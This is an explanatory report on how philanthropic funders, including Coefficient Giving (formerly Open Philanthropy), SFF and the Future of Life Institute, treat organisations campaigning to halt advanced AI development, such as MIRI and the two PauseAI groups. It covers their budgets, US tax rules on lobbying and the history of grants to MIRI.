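# How philanthropic funders treat campaigns to halt AI development

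## What is halt advocacy, and who could pay for it?

Halt advocacy is campaigning for governments to stop or pause the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence, usually through an international treaty. A few small non-profit organisations do most of this campaigning. Their income comes from donations, so how much they can campaign depends on a few rich donors and on the foundations and advisers who help spend those donors' money.

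The case for a halt begins with doubt about alignment, the effort to make superhuman AI act according to human values. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, argues in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* that alignment research has advanced much more slowly than AI, that the question of which values a superintelligence should have is far from settled, and that one friendly system would not necessarily stop an unfriendly one. An alignment pessimist is someone who doubts that researchers can make vastly superhuman AI safe in the time available.

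The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes an extremely pessimistic view, holding that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques (MIRI, 2025). Someone who thinks the danger is considerably lower can still want a halt, since even a modest chance of such an outcome might justify waiting until researchers know more.

### What counts as a halt

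The campaign group PauseAI published one of the more detailed halt proposals, which called for a treaty for all members of the United Nations and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites (PauseAI, 2024). Developers would need the agency's approval for large training runs, and nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without a guarantee of its safety. "More powerful" meant more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. Inspectors would track chips, visit data centres and rely on whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans, would stay legal. Companies passed those thresholds long ago, and in 2026 PauseAI asks more simply for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by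 a binding treaty.

MIRI's researchers want something similar. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research. Scher conceded that verification would be hard, particularly when inspectors had to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work.

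The difference between a pause and a stop is smaller than the words suggest. PauseAI's 2024 text would keep the ban until developers could build such systems safely and under democratic control, and the ban would never end if alignment proved unsolvable. The Existential Risk Observatory's proposal is milder. As the group explained in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, governments would agree now to pause later if AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable, whereas halt organisations want the pause without waiting for that finding.

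Ordinary regulation lets development continue under certain conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Under such a law, a regulator could keep one model off the market while its maker trained the next.

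Heck was following up an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed, but this did not amount to joining the halt campaign. Amodei wrote that under the plan "progress will still seem fast", and on another occasion he rejected a stop or pause as impossible, citing foreign rivals and the financial interests opposed to it. The most concrete step was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

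Slowing of this kind also depends on rivals matching one another's pace. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Antitrust law is another. Within days, the companies faced a suit alleging that they had coordinated a slowdown at their paying subscribers' expense (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Halt advocates want governments to impose the limit, so their plan does not depend on a private agreement between competitors.

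*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) falls somewhere between the two. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they left open whether anyone should use those tools. Some of them, such as a way to check what other countries are training, would also be useful for a halt, so a funder that does not support a halt can still help a halt campaign by funding verification research.

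### The organisations

PauseAI began in 2023 and has national groups, mostly of volunteers, in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate legal entity rather than a branch, as Holly Elmore, who runs it, explained in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. It combines grassroots organising with lobbying of lawmakers, and it wants a treaty to pause frontier AI until there is representative oversight and developers can proceed safely, according to *Holly Elmore*, the Future of Life Institute's profile of its founder. In 2026 PauseAI announced that it no longer endorsed PauseAI US's leadership and condemned attacks on people's character. Volunteers and critics argued at length about the split under the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Donors now have to choose between two organisations with similar names and the same central demand.

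Stop AI is a protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. A member of its legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage in San Francisco in November 2025. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) also reports that a cofounder disappeared after an alleged assault on another leader in a dispute over nonviolence. The group says that it removed two cofounders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

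Before it turned to halt advocacy, MIRI worked mainly on the technical problem of building superhuman AI without catastrophe, from 2000 until about 2022. It now has a communications team that warns the public and a governance team that drafts treaties and briefs officials, and it does only a little alignment research. Its best-known product is the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

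ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti heads, focuses on persuading politicians and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Miotti earlier helped write *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that would forbid AI systems above a set amount of computing.

The Future of Life Institute is the best-known organisation on the list and the hardest to classify, because it also works on many other issues and makes grants as well as funding its own work. It organised the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training systems beyond GPT-4. It later gathered AI researchers, faith leaders and national security staff for its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

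### The funders

Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. The foundation has no staff and relies on Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The couple cofounded Coefficient Giving, and Tuna chairs it. It also advises other donors, and in 2025 it directed over $200 million of their money.

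Tuna divides the funder's AI safety work into finding out what advanced systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards, and training people for the field. She mentions think tanks and journalism but not public campaigning, although a short interview answer is not a complete statement of policy.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant recommendations for a few donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype. It uses a procedure called the S-process to turn several recommenders' separate judgements into grants. In 2025 it offered MIRI a matching grant. The Future of Life Institute, which got most of its money from a cryptocurrency gift by Vitalik Buterin, also makes grants to other organisations.

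Smaller sums come from other sources. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly modest grants, many to individuals. Manifund is a website where people post projects and donors fund them publicly. One donor there reported giving $90,000 to PauseAI US, a large sum for an organisation with a handful of staff.

### What American tax law allows

Tax rules limit political work by non-profits, but they explain only part of why foundations avoid halt campaigns.

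PauseAI US is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts. Such a charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities. By default, the IRS judges this on all the circumstances, counting volunteers' hours as well as paid time and money. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption.

That test is vague, which is awkward for a volunteer movement, but most charities can choose a numerical one instead. Under the limits in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity may spend on lobbying 20 percent of its first $500,000 of charitable expenditure, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of anything above $1.5 million, up to $1 million a year. A group that spends $500,000 may spend $100,000 of it on lobbying. For a budget of $8 million, which is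 MIRI's central projection for 2026, the limit would be $550,000. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively over four years may lose its tax exemption.

Lobbying also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, an appeal to the public generally counts as lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it and encourages people to act, such as by writing to their senators. Discussing a broad problem does not count. Unpaid volunteers' expenses for taking a petition door to door do not count either, but the charity's costs of training them do.

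A proposed treaty counts as "legislation" only once the President's representative begins to negotiate the American position with the other parties. Until then, a charity that urges the public to demand a treaty is, on a plain reading, not lobbying, though it is lobbying if it asks Congress for a bill or resolution to the same end.

Social welfare groups organised under section 501(c)(4) have more freedom. They can make lobbying their main work and take some part in elections. The Supreme Court expanded what they can do in elections in 2010, when it allowed corporations, including non-profits, to spend without limit on independent election messages, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background*. Donors generally cannot deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, but the public generally cannot see details identifying large donors, as Chung (2025) notes in *Tax-Exempt Organizations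 Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*.

Private foundations such as Good Ventures face the strictest rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a foundation owes an excise tax on any lobbying expenditure, without the allowance that public charities have. Grants it earmarks for lobbying are also taxable. An IRS information letter (2004) defines earmarking as an oral or written agreement that the recipient will use the money to lobby.

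Without such an agreement, a foundation may give general support to a public charity that lobbies. The grant stays free of the tax even if the charity later spends it on legislative work, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*. If a grant is for a specific project, the foundation's grants to that project for the year also may not exceed the part of its budget that is not lobbying, according to the IRS's *Specific project grants*. For example, a foundation could give up to $200,000 to a $300,000 treaty project that includes $100,000 of lobbying.

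A 501(c)(4) group is harder for a foundation to fund. The foundation must make all reasonable efforts to ensure that the group does not spend the money on lobbying, which is what such a group does best. It can pay for contact with executive officials about regulations and other non-legislative policy, because the IRS does not treat that as lobbying.

Private foundations have no comparable leeway on elections. They are 501(c)(3) organisations, all of which the tax code bars from political campaigns (Political Law Briefing, 2026). A foundation that backed a candidate sympathetic to a halt would risk losing its tax exemption and owing an excise tax. As private individuals, Moskovitz and Tallinn can give to 501(c)(4) groups, and an American citizen can also give to candidates within the limits of election law. Neither kind of gift qualifies for a charitable deduction.

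So tax law would allow Good Ventures to give PauseAI US a grant for general support, and a foundation that declines to make such a grant needs some other reason.

### Three bets for a pessimist

Instead of campaigning, someone who expects alignment to fail can make the inside-lab bet, which means joining a company that builds advanced AI and working on safety there. The employer pays for this work with investors' money and sales revenue, so no donor has to agree to it. Insiders can speak up, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did, and they may learn things that outsiders cannot. Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for any of these companies. Other supporters of a pause value the safety research done there, and the quarrel between the two PauseAIs was partly about how to talk about the people who do it.

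The enhancement bet is to raise human intelligence until people can solve alignment, perhaps by choosing among embryos or by connecting brains to computers. Investors pay for the parts that a company can sell, such as embryo screening and brain implants, but research that is not close to a product needs philanthropists. The embryo route is slow, because a child born next year will not start doing research for two decades. For anyone who expects superintelligence sooner than that, this route is worth funding only if AI development is halted.

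Halt advocacy has no customers and no employer with revenue to fund it, so it depends on donations. Even an established organization's donations can become uncertain when it changes strategy. When MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years, in late 2025, it told supporters that it did not know how many of the donors to its earlier work would also fund communications and governance.

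## How much money does halt advocacy receive, and who gives it?

MIRI has far more money than either of the two PauseAI organizations. It expects to spend about $8 million in 2026, whereas PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 in total from its founding in 2023 to mid-2026. Even MIRI depends on very few donors, with three supplying almost 90% of what it raised in its latest campaign.

### MIRI's 2025 fundraiser

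MIRI had savings from large gifts in 2020 and 2021, so it could take up halt advocacy without first asking donors whether they would fund it. As a result, people who had given money for alignment research paid for much of the early halt campaign, probably without expecting to.

MIRI's savings were shrinking by late 2025. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, near the top of its 2019 to 2024 range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million, and to end the year with $10 million. It aims to hold two years of expenses in reserve, or $16 million at a projected $8 million a year, so it set out to raise $6 million. The bestselling book had not helped, because it cost more to produce and promote than it earned.

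SFF's matching grant was worth up to $1.6 million, so MIRI needed $4.4 million from other donors to reach its goal. It also set a stretch target of $10 million, which would have let it hire faster and try more experiments. At the time, MIRI did not know whether it would add one or two people to its communications team of about seven, or many more.

About 350 donors gave MIRI $1,802,437, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). More than 70 percent of that arrived on or after Christmas Day, and almost a third on 31 December alone. SFF's match brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the goal. MIRI still called the fundraiser the strongest in its history. It suspected that a fall in cryptocurrency prices had deterred some donors, since cryptocurrency holders had given generously in boom years.

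MIRI had asked whether its old supporters would follow it into politics, and a good many did. The 155 returning donors gave 62 percent of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. The new strategy (or the book) also attracted 195 new donors, who gave an average of about $3,500 each. These figures don't show how many earlier supporters stopped giving.

Two much larger gifts followed. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, which took MIRI past its $6 million goal, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI had expected to spend much of the year raising money, but its reserves roughly tripled, enough to last more than three years at its projected spending.

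These donations total about $16.3 million, of which Moskovitz, the anonymous donor and SFF supplied 89 percent. The other 350 donors together gave enough to run MIRI for less than three months, though SFF's $1.6 million also depended on them.

### PauseAI's search for money

In June 2026, a few months after MIRI's windfall, PauseAI told prospective donors that its own money would run out in October.

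Volunteers had done most of PauseAI's work until then. Maxime Fournes, now its chief executive, worked full time for two years without pay, mostly on building up the French branch, and in its early period the central organisation could afford only two contractors. After a change of leadership in December 2025, it hired a small executive team and several country organisers, which raised the cost of keeping it running. Its past spending works out at at most about $200,000 a year, but PauseAI put the minimum it needs to keep running at $300,000 a year, about what MIRI expects to spend every two weeks. That amount would pay the executive team and cover two training conferences.

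PauseAI said it could carry out its plan with about $1 million a year. It would hire an operations director, a policy director, two more regional organisers and a fundraiser, give new national groups start-up money, and expand into Asia, where it has contacts but no organised presence. About $3.5 million a year would pay for five regional organisers instead of two, public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the European Union, a content team, PauseAI's first paid advertising, and about ten times as much support for the national groups.

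October was when the money in hand would run out, not a planned closing date. The national groups could probably continue for a while without the central organisation, since most of them are largely self-sufficient. The French group, for example, has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. But the groups would lose training, coordination across countries, and shared tools such as software that helps people write to their representatives.

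PauseAI argues that money spent on public organising makes other policy work more effective. A politician may hear a briefing on AI risk, agree with it and still do nothing, because no voters are asking for action. PauseAI says Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. On this view, donors who pay for expert briefings should also pay to organise constituents, whose support would make it politically safe to act on the briefings.

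PauseAI did a lot with its $600,000. In February 2026 it held a conference at the European Parliament, attended by eight members, and helped organise a march of about 300 people in London, which it describes as the largest AI safety protest so far. Twelve national groups ran a joint campaign around an AI summit in India and sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. These figures measure activity, but a donor would also want to know whether any government moved closer to a pause. The best sign PauseAI offers is that Brando Benifei, a legislator who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, responded to the Brussels conference by suggesting conditional restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds.

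The record is weaker evidence of what a larger PauseAI would achieve. PauseAI acknowledges that national groups ran most of the visible events of early 2026 and that most of the planning predated its new leadership. The low cost also reflects unpaid labour, which does not grow in proportion to a budget. Fournes is at least 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. PauseAI has never had that much money, so the figure is based on his judgement.

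PauseAI acknowledges that it risks taking money that would do more good elsewhere. It hopes to avoid this by finding donors who would not otherwise give to AI safety. MIRI's 195 new donors suggest that halt advocacy can attract such people, although some may have moved their giving from another AI safety group.

### Grants and gifts to PauseAI US

The other PauseAI organization, PauseAI US, has at least one institutional supporter, the Future of Life Institute. The institute's May 2026 grant page, *PauseAI US*, lists a recommended $200,000 for raising public awareness and building community engagement. The grant supports the message that nobody should build powerful AI systems until people know how to keep them safe. That is close to a plain statement of the case for a halt, so the grant funds halt advocacy itself.

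The sum is large for PauseAI US and about as much as PauseAI has spent in an average year, but it is tiny for the Future of Life Institute. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning, put the institute's endowment at $400 million in 2024. If that is still about right, the institute could pay for PauseAI's most ambitious plan with less than 1 percent of its endowment each year. So it cannot be giving halt campaigns so little because it is short of money. It also campaigns itself, and may prefer to spend the money on its own work.

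Individual donors have given money too. The $90,000 gift that a donor reported on Manifund was nearly half the size of the institute's grant. Dickens found some of the pitches on that site much better than the fundraising material he was used to, and one changed his mind about an organisation he had doubted.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that in 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, announced a new funder whose first money comes from Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. A halt organisation that applies there will deal with different decision-makers, but much of the money will have come from existing donors.

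The figures below for MIRI and PauseAI cover each organisation as a whole, while those for PauseAI US are two separate contributions to an unstated total.

| Organisation | Money | Main known donors | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | About $7.1 million spent in 2025; about $16.3 million raised | Moskovitz, an anonymous donor, SFF and about 350 others | December 2025 to early 2026 |
| PauseAI | Less than $600,000 in total | Grants and individual gifts; members' dues in France | 2023 to June 2026 |
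| PauseAI US | $200,000 recommended; $90,000 reported | Future of Life Institute; a donor on Manifund | May 2026 for the grant |

### Why one donor chose PauseAI US

Dickens, an individual donor, reviewed 28 organisations in November 2024 and decided how to divide $40,000. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund, a one-person project to test which messages about AI risk persuade people. He had already given the remaining $5,000 to PauseAI.

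He did not think researchers were on course to solve alignment in time, but public support for regulation had turned out to be stronger than he expected. He was 80 percent confident that policy was the more promising approach.

Dickens then built a rough model in which a donation, like a vote, has value only if it changes the result. If the world will spend *S* dollars on alignment research and a solution would cost *C*, an extra gift of *d* dollars matters only if *C* falls between *S* and *S* + *d*. He guessed that a solution might cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. If he had been fairly sure of both numbers, the chance of changing the result would have been practically zero. But he was very unsure of them, so the plausible ranges overlapped and a gift to research kept some value.

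In Dickens's model, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, the ratio rose above 1,000, but research was more cost-effective if researchers had close to an even chance of solving alignment without any government intervention. Dickens called the inputs made-up, and he had decided to favour policy before he built the model. The model is more useful for showing what his conclusion depends on than as evidence for it. Someone who thinks alignment research is reasonably likely to succeed could accept the model's structure and still give to researchers.

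In choosing among policy groups, Dickens leaned towards thinking that persuading officials did more good than persuading the public if both had similar funding, but he was only 60 percent confident. By his reckoning, though, almost none of the money in AI safety went to public advocacy, and institutional funders particularly disliked protests. An individual who did not share their dislike could therefore find good opportunities they had left unfunded. He ranked PauseAI US second of the 28, behind the message-testing project. That project needed little money, which was partly why he liked it, so PauseAI US got three quarters of the total.

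He also liked what he saw of the organisation. PauseAI US worked in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, and its only lobbyist, though junior, was getting a good number of meetings with congressional offices. He found stronger evidence that protests work than he had expected, but gave it little weight because he distrusted sociological research in general. He had spent only an hour or two on each organisation and warned that he could be badly wrong about many of them. He disclosed that he knew some of the people at PauseAI.

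The most substantial objection came from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought the outcome might depend on how much effort AI companies put into alignment during a short period of very fast progress. If campaigners had by then made safety look like a cause championed by the companies' enemies, executives might put less effort into it, and a few good laws might not make up for that. He leaned towards activism that achieved a lot relative to the goodwill it lost, and he was most hopeful about preparing a pause campaign for later, when the danger would be more obvious.

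Dickens replied that this relied on several strong assumptions, including that alignment was basically easy and that company leaders were open to persuasion. He also said Alexander had made him less certain. He did not really expect pause protests to succeed, and was choosing what seemed the least bad of several bad plans. He still planned on the $30,000 but had not settled on it, and he invited readers to talk him out of it.

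His argument from neglect favours an organisation less as it gets richer. He ranked MIRI fifth, partly because its work was less neglected than PauseAI US's, and MIRI has since raised $16.3 million. A donor who followed the same reasoning in 2026 would have even more reason to prefer the PauseAI groups.

### How small is this beside the rest of AI safety?

Coefficient Giving has made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Redwood runs on this grant, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The grant is 60 times PauseAI's total spending since 2023 and four and a half times MIRI's projected budget for 2026.

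Policy research has received large sums too. By Dickens's count in 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that works on AI among other subjects, had received $105 million from Open Philanthropy. A shortage of money across the whole field therefore cannot explain why PauseAI is small. The comparison doesn't prove that halt organisations deserve more, because technical researchers need computing power and command high salaries, and a volunteer movement might not be able to use $36 million well. PauseAI's most ambitious budget is only a tenth of that.

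Some people who have worked in grassroots organising draw a stronger conclusion. Vael Gates wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that grassroots groups, both charities and 501(c)(4)s, were "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Gates was writing in late November, a month after PauseAI's money was due to run out, and thought that grassroots and communications work was arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given how urgent it was.

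Gates also described how a funding shortage might sustain itself. An organisation that is always close to running out of money becomes cautious and drops its more ambitious projects, so it has less to show the next donor. Money also takes time to arrive and more time to have an effect, so Gates wanted donors to act within weeks rather than months. PauseAI's request for a fundraiser fits this account, since an organisation with only a few months of funding left has to spend much of its effort on staying open.

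Gates is not neutral, having founded a grassroots group called Humans in Control and previously done this work full time. Most of the post is a directory in which the groups wrote most of their own entries, and nobody independently checked the claims. It is good evidence of what organisers think they need. The case that they are underfunded is stronger where outsiders can check the sums, as with the Future of Life Institute's grant, but even there a low figure shows only that a group receives little. Whether it should receive more depends on how much good the extra money would do.

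### Narrow and broad counts

Depending on what one counts, halt advocacy gets a few million dollars a year or belongs to a movement worth billions.

A narrow count includes only groups whose main public demand is a halt. MIRI's projected spending, PauseAI's average annual spending and the Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI US total about $8.4 million a year, nearly all of it MIRI's. Adding PauseAI US's other donations and Stop AI's funding would raise the total somewhat, and including ControlAI could raise it considerably.

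MIRI's central projection for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. Outreach is less than half of that budget, but some of the research also seems to count as halt advocacy. It includes most of the governance work, and a campaign for a treaty needs people who can draft one and explain how inspectors would enforce it.

A somewhat broader count would include groups that want governments to be able to stop AI development but do not mainly demand an immediate halt. One such group in 2024 was the Center for AI Policy, which wanted the US government to have what it called a stop button for AI. It proposed permits for the most advanced systems and emergency powers to shut down one that was going out of control. Its target budget for 2025 was $1.6 million, eight times PauseAI's average annual spending, and Dickens reported that it was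 well short of raising that amount.

If a broad count included the Future of Life Institute, its $400 million endowment would exceed the combined funding of every halt organisation. Most of that money is unspent, and much of what the institute spends goes to other issues. Tallinn's giving is also hard to count, because only part of it supports a slowdown. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that his priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI as well as constructive uses of it, such as healthcare technology.

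The broadest counts come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of the movement, who tries to trace all the money behind concern about existential risk from AI. In 2023 she counted half a billion dollars since 2014. Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's AI panic, attributed this money to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. By late 2025 her total was more than $1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that she had documented hundreds of groups promoting strict regulation or moratoriums and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Her total was $2.879 billion in her map of October 2026.

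That last total does not measure money spent, because the map includes grantmakers, and a dollar they pass on can be counted in both their total and the recipient's. One of these grantmakers, Macroscopic Ventures, is a non-profit that gave away about $30 million in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. It also invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, and money held in shares has not gone to any campaign.

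Most of the $2.879 billion isn't for halting AI either. Macroscopic works on conflict, the misuse of AI by malevolent people and the welfare of AI systems, and its past grantees include a university programme on animal and machine minds and an institute for AI law. Weiss-Blatt's totals cover efforts to study or reduce existential risk in general, including technical research of the kind that AI companies also fund. PauseAI's total spending since 2023 equals about $1 for every $4,800 on the map.

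Weiss-Blatt is right that a few rich donors matter a great deal, and MIRI's fundraiser shows the same on a smaller scale. But Weiss-Blatt's totals would count both a group that tests models for a developer and a group that wants to shut that developer down, so they don't measure the budget of a campaign to stop AI.

Election spending makes the broad count depend even more on how it is defined. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October that political action committees favouring AI safety had become major funders in that year's American elections. Their main opponent, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others, but received no new donations in the third quarter. The pro-safety committees' money should count as funding for AI restrictions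 of any kind, but as funding for a halt only if they ask candidates to support one.

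## How has Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, treated halt organisations?

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.6 million in general support between 2016 and 2020, when MIRI was still mainly a research group. It has made no known grant to MIRI since then, and no known grant to PauseAI or PauseAI US. It has not published a policy on halt advocacy under either name. Outsiders have to infer its attitude from its grants, its calls for proposals, and the statements and actions of its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz.

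### The research grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, giving $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It also published an unusually frank explanation of why it had not given more.

Most of MIRI's work at the time was theoretical research, called agent foundations, on how an ideal reasoner should think. One example is how confident a computer should be in mathematical statements it hasn't checked, given that it can't check them all. MIRI submitted five recent results for review. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and its purpose.

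The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. According to one summary of the advisers' discussion, an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that unless the reviewers had much more time to discuss the work with its researchers, they would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress.

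Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave a smaller sum, partly because it thought its own assessment might be wrong and partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in depth. It also warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

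Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's pessimism in its favour. MIRI put unusually high odds on a catastrophe and doubted that anyone would easily find general safety measures. Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit from some people concentrating on how the standard approaches could fail.

Open Philanthropy was less happy with MIRI's undiplomatic style, which it believed had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI. It expected these effects to continue. In 2016 this was a secondary worry, because MIRI's main product was research. MIRI now spends more on outreach than on research, so the same worry would presumably matter much more to a funder today.

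The argument about papers reflected a deeper disagreement about how hard alignment is. MIRI thought people were unlikely to make advanced AI safe without a much more principled understanding of its reasoning than machine learning allowed. Someone who believes that and sees deep learning improve very quickly could fairly easily come to want a halt.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy made a new grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. One review was a major reason for the grant. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* explains that a highly regarded machine learning researcher had written very positively about MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but staff now saw a better case that the research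 might be extremely valuable. In 2016, staff had also worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than they intended, because they had made few other grants in the field, but by 2017 they had made several more.

A committee set the size of the next two grants to MIRI by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy explained these grants more briefly than before, in little more than a sentence saying that the pros and cons looked much the same. The 2019 grant was $2,652,500 over two years, including money added in November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The 2020 grant of $7,703,750 was Open Philanthropy's largest to MIRI.

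| Year | Grant to MIRI for general support | How Open Philanthropy decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Staff, after a technical review that left them with strong reservations |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | Staff, after one very positive outside review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Committee |

Good Ventures paid $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The other $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site. The wiki is not a strong source, but its figure exactly matches the difference between the official figures for the whole grant and for Good Ventures' share.

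The last grant was fifteen times as large as the first, although Open Philanthropy's published opinion of the research had improved only a little. In those years an organisation could evidently get a lot of money from Open Philanthropy without convincing the funder that its main programme was right.

### Why did the grants stop?

Whether MIRI lost this support because it demanded a halt depends on the order of events. By 2020, Open Philanthropy was covering about 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, according to Longterm Wiki. A renewal would therefore have been due around the start of 2022. MIRI worked mainly on technical research until about then, though its change of course began in 2020, according to the wiki.

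Open Philanthropy made its last grant to MIRI before MIRI began campaigning for a halt, and the reservations it published in 2016 were not about a halt. The lack of a renewal is harder to interpret because it came at about the time MIRI was changing direction. The halt demand may have ended the funding, but the dates don't show that it did.

There are at least two other plausible explanations. One is that MIRI already had plenty of money. Its revenue reached $25.6 million in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki, partly because Vitalik Buterin gave it several million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency. That was more than three times what MIRI spent in any year from 2019 to 2024. Open Philanthropy had been trying to cover about half of MIRI's budget, so it had little reason to add to a reserve of that size, and MIRI may not have asked it to.

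The other explanation is that MIRI stopped most of the research Open Philanthropy had been funding. The 2016 warning about renewal was about the value of that research, so Open Philanthropy could have ended its support for this reason alone, even if MIRI's new work had been uncontroversial.

Both explanations fit 2022 better than 2025. By late 2025 MIRI was drawing down its savings and asking the public for $6 million. Funders could also judge its new work, a public warning and a draft international agreement. When MIRI thanked its donors the following year, it named SFF, Moskovitz and many individuals, but not Coefficient Giving. MIRI's savings could no longer explain the lack of a grant, so Coefficient Giving had presumably either judged the new work and decided not to fund it, or never seriously considered it.

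### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and that by default it would not take on new ones in the near future. It still expected to give more in the areas where it already worked, including AI safety.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced that Good Ventures would not fund some kinds of work, and he apologised to the grantees who were losing support. His only example was research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, which his staff had been interested in exploring.

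Neither organisation published a full list. Readers who knew of other cuts mentioned wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Habryka complained that the new policy amounted to a blacklist of the rationalist community, a network of people interested in reasoning well, many of whom met through LessWrong. No one mentioned cuts to halt advocacy. By then Open Philanthropy was not known to fund any halt organisation, so it probably had none to drop.

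The limits on new work probably mattered more to halt organisations than the cuts did. Berger said that his staff would face a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. Habryka predicted that they would no longer be able to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but wasn't sure about Habryka's claim that the change was huge. A programme officer who wanted to fund PauseAI would have been proposing a new and contentious kind of grant to a donor who wanted fewer disputes, so Open Philanthropy's choices after mid-2024 are not a reliable guide to what its staff thought.

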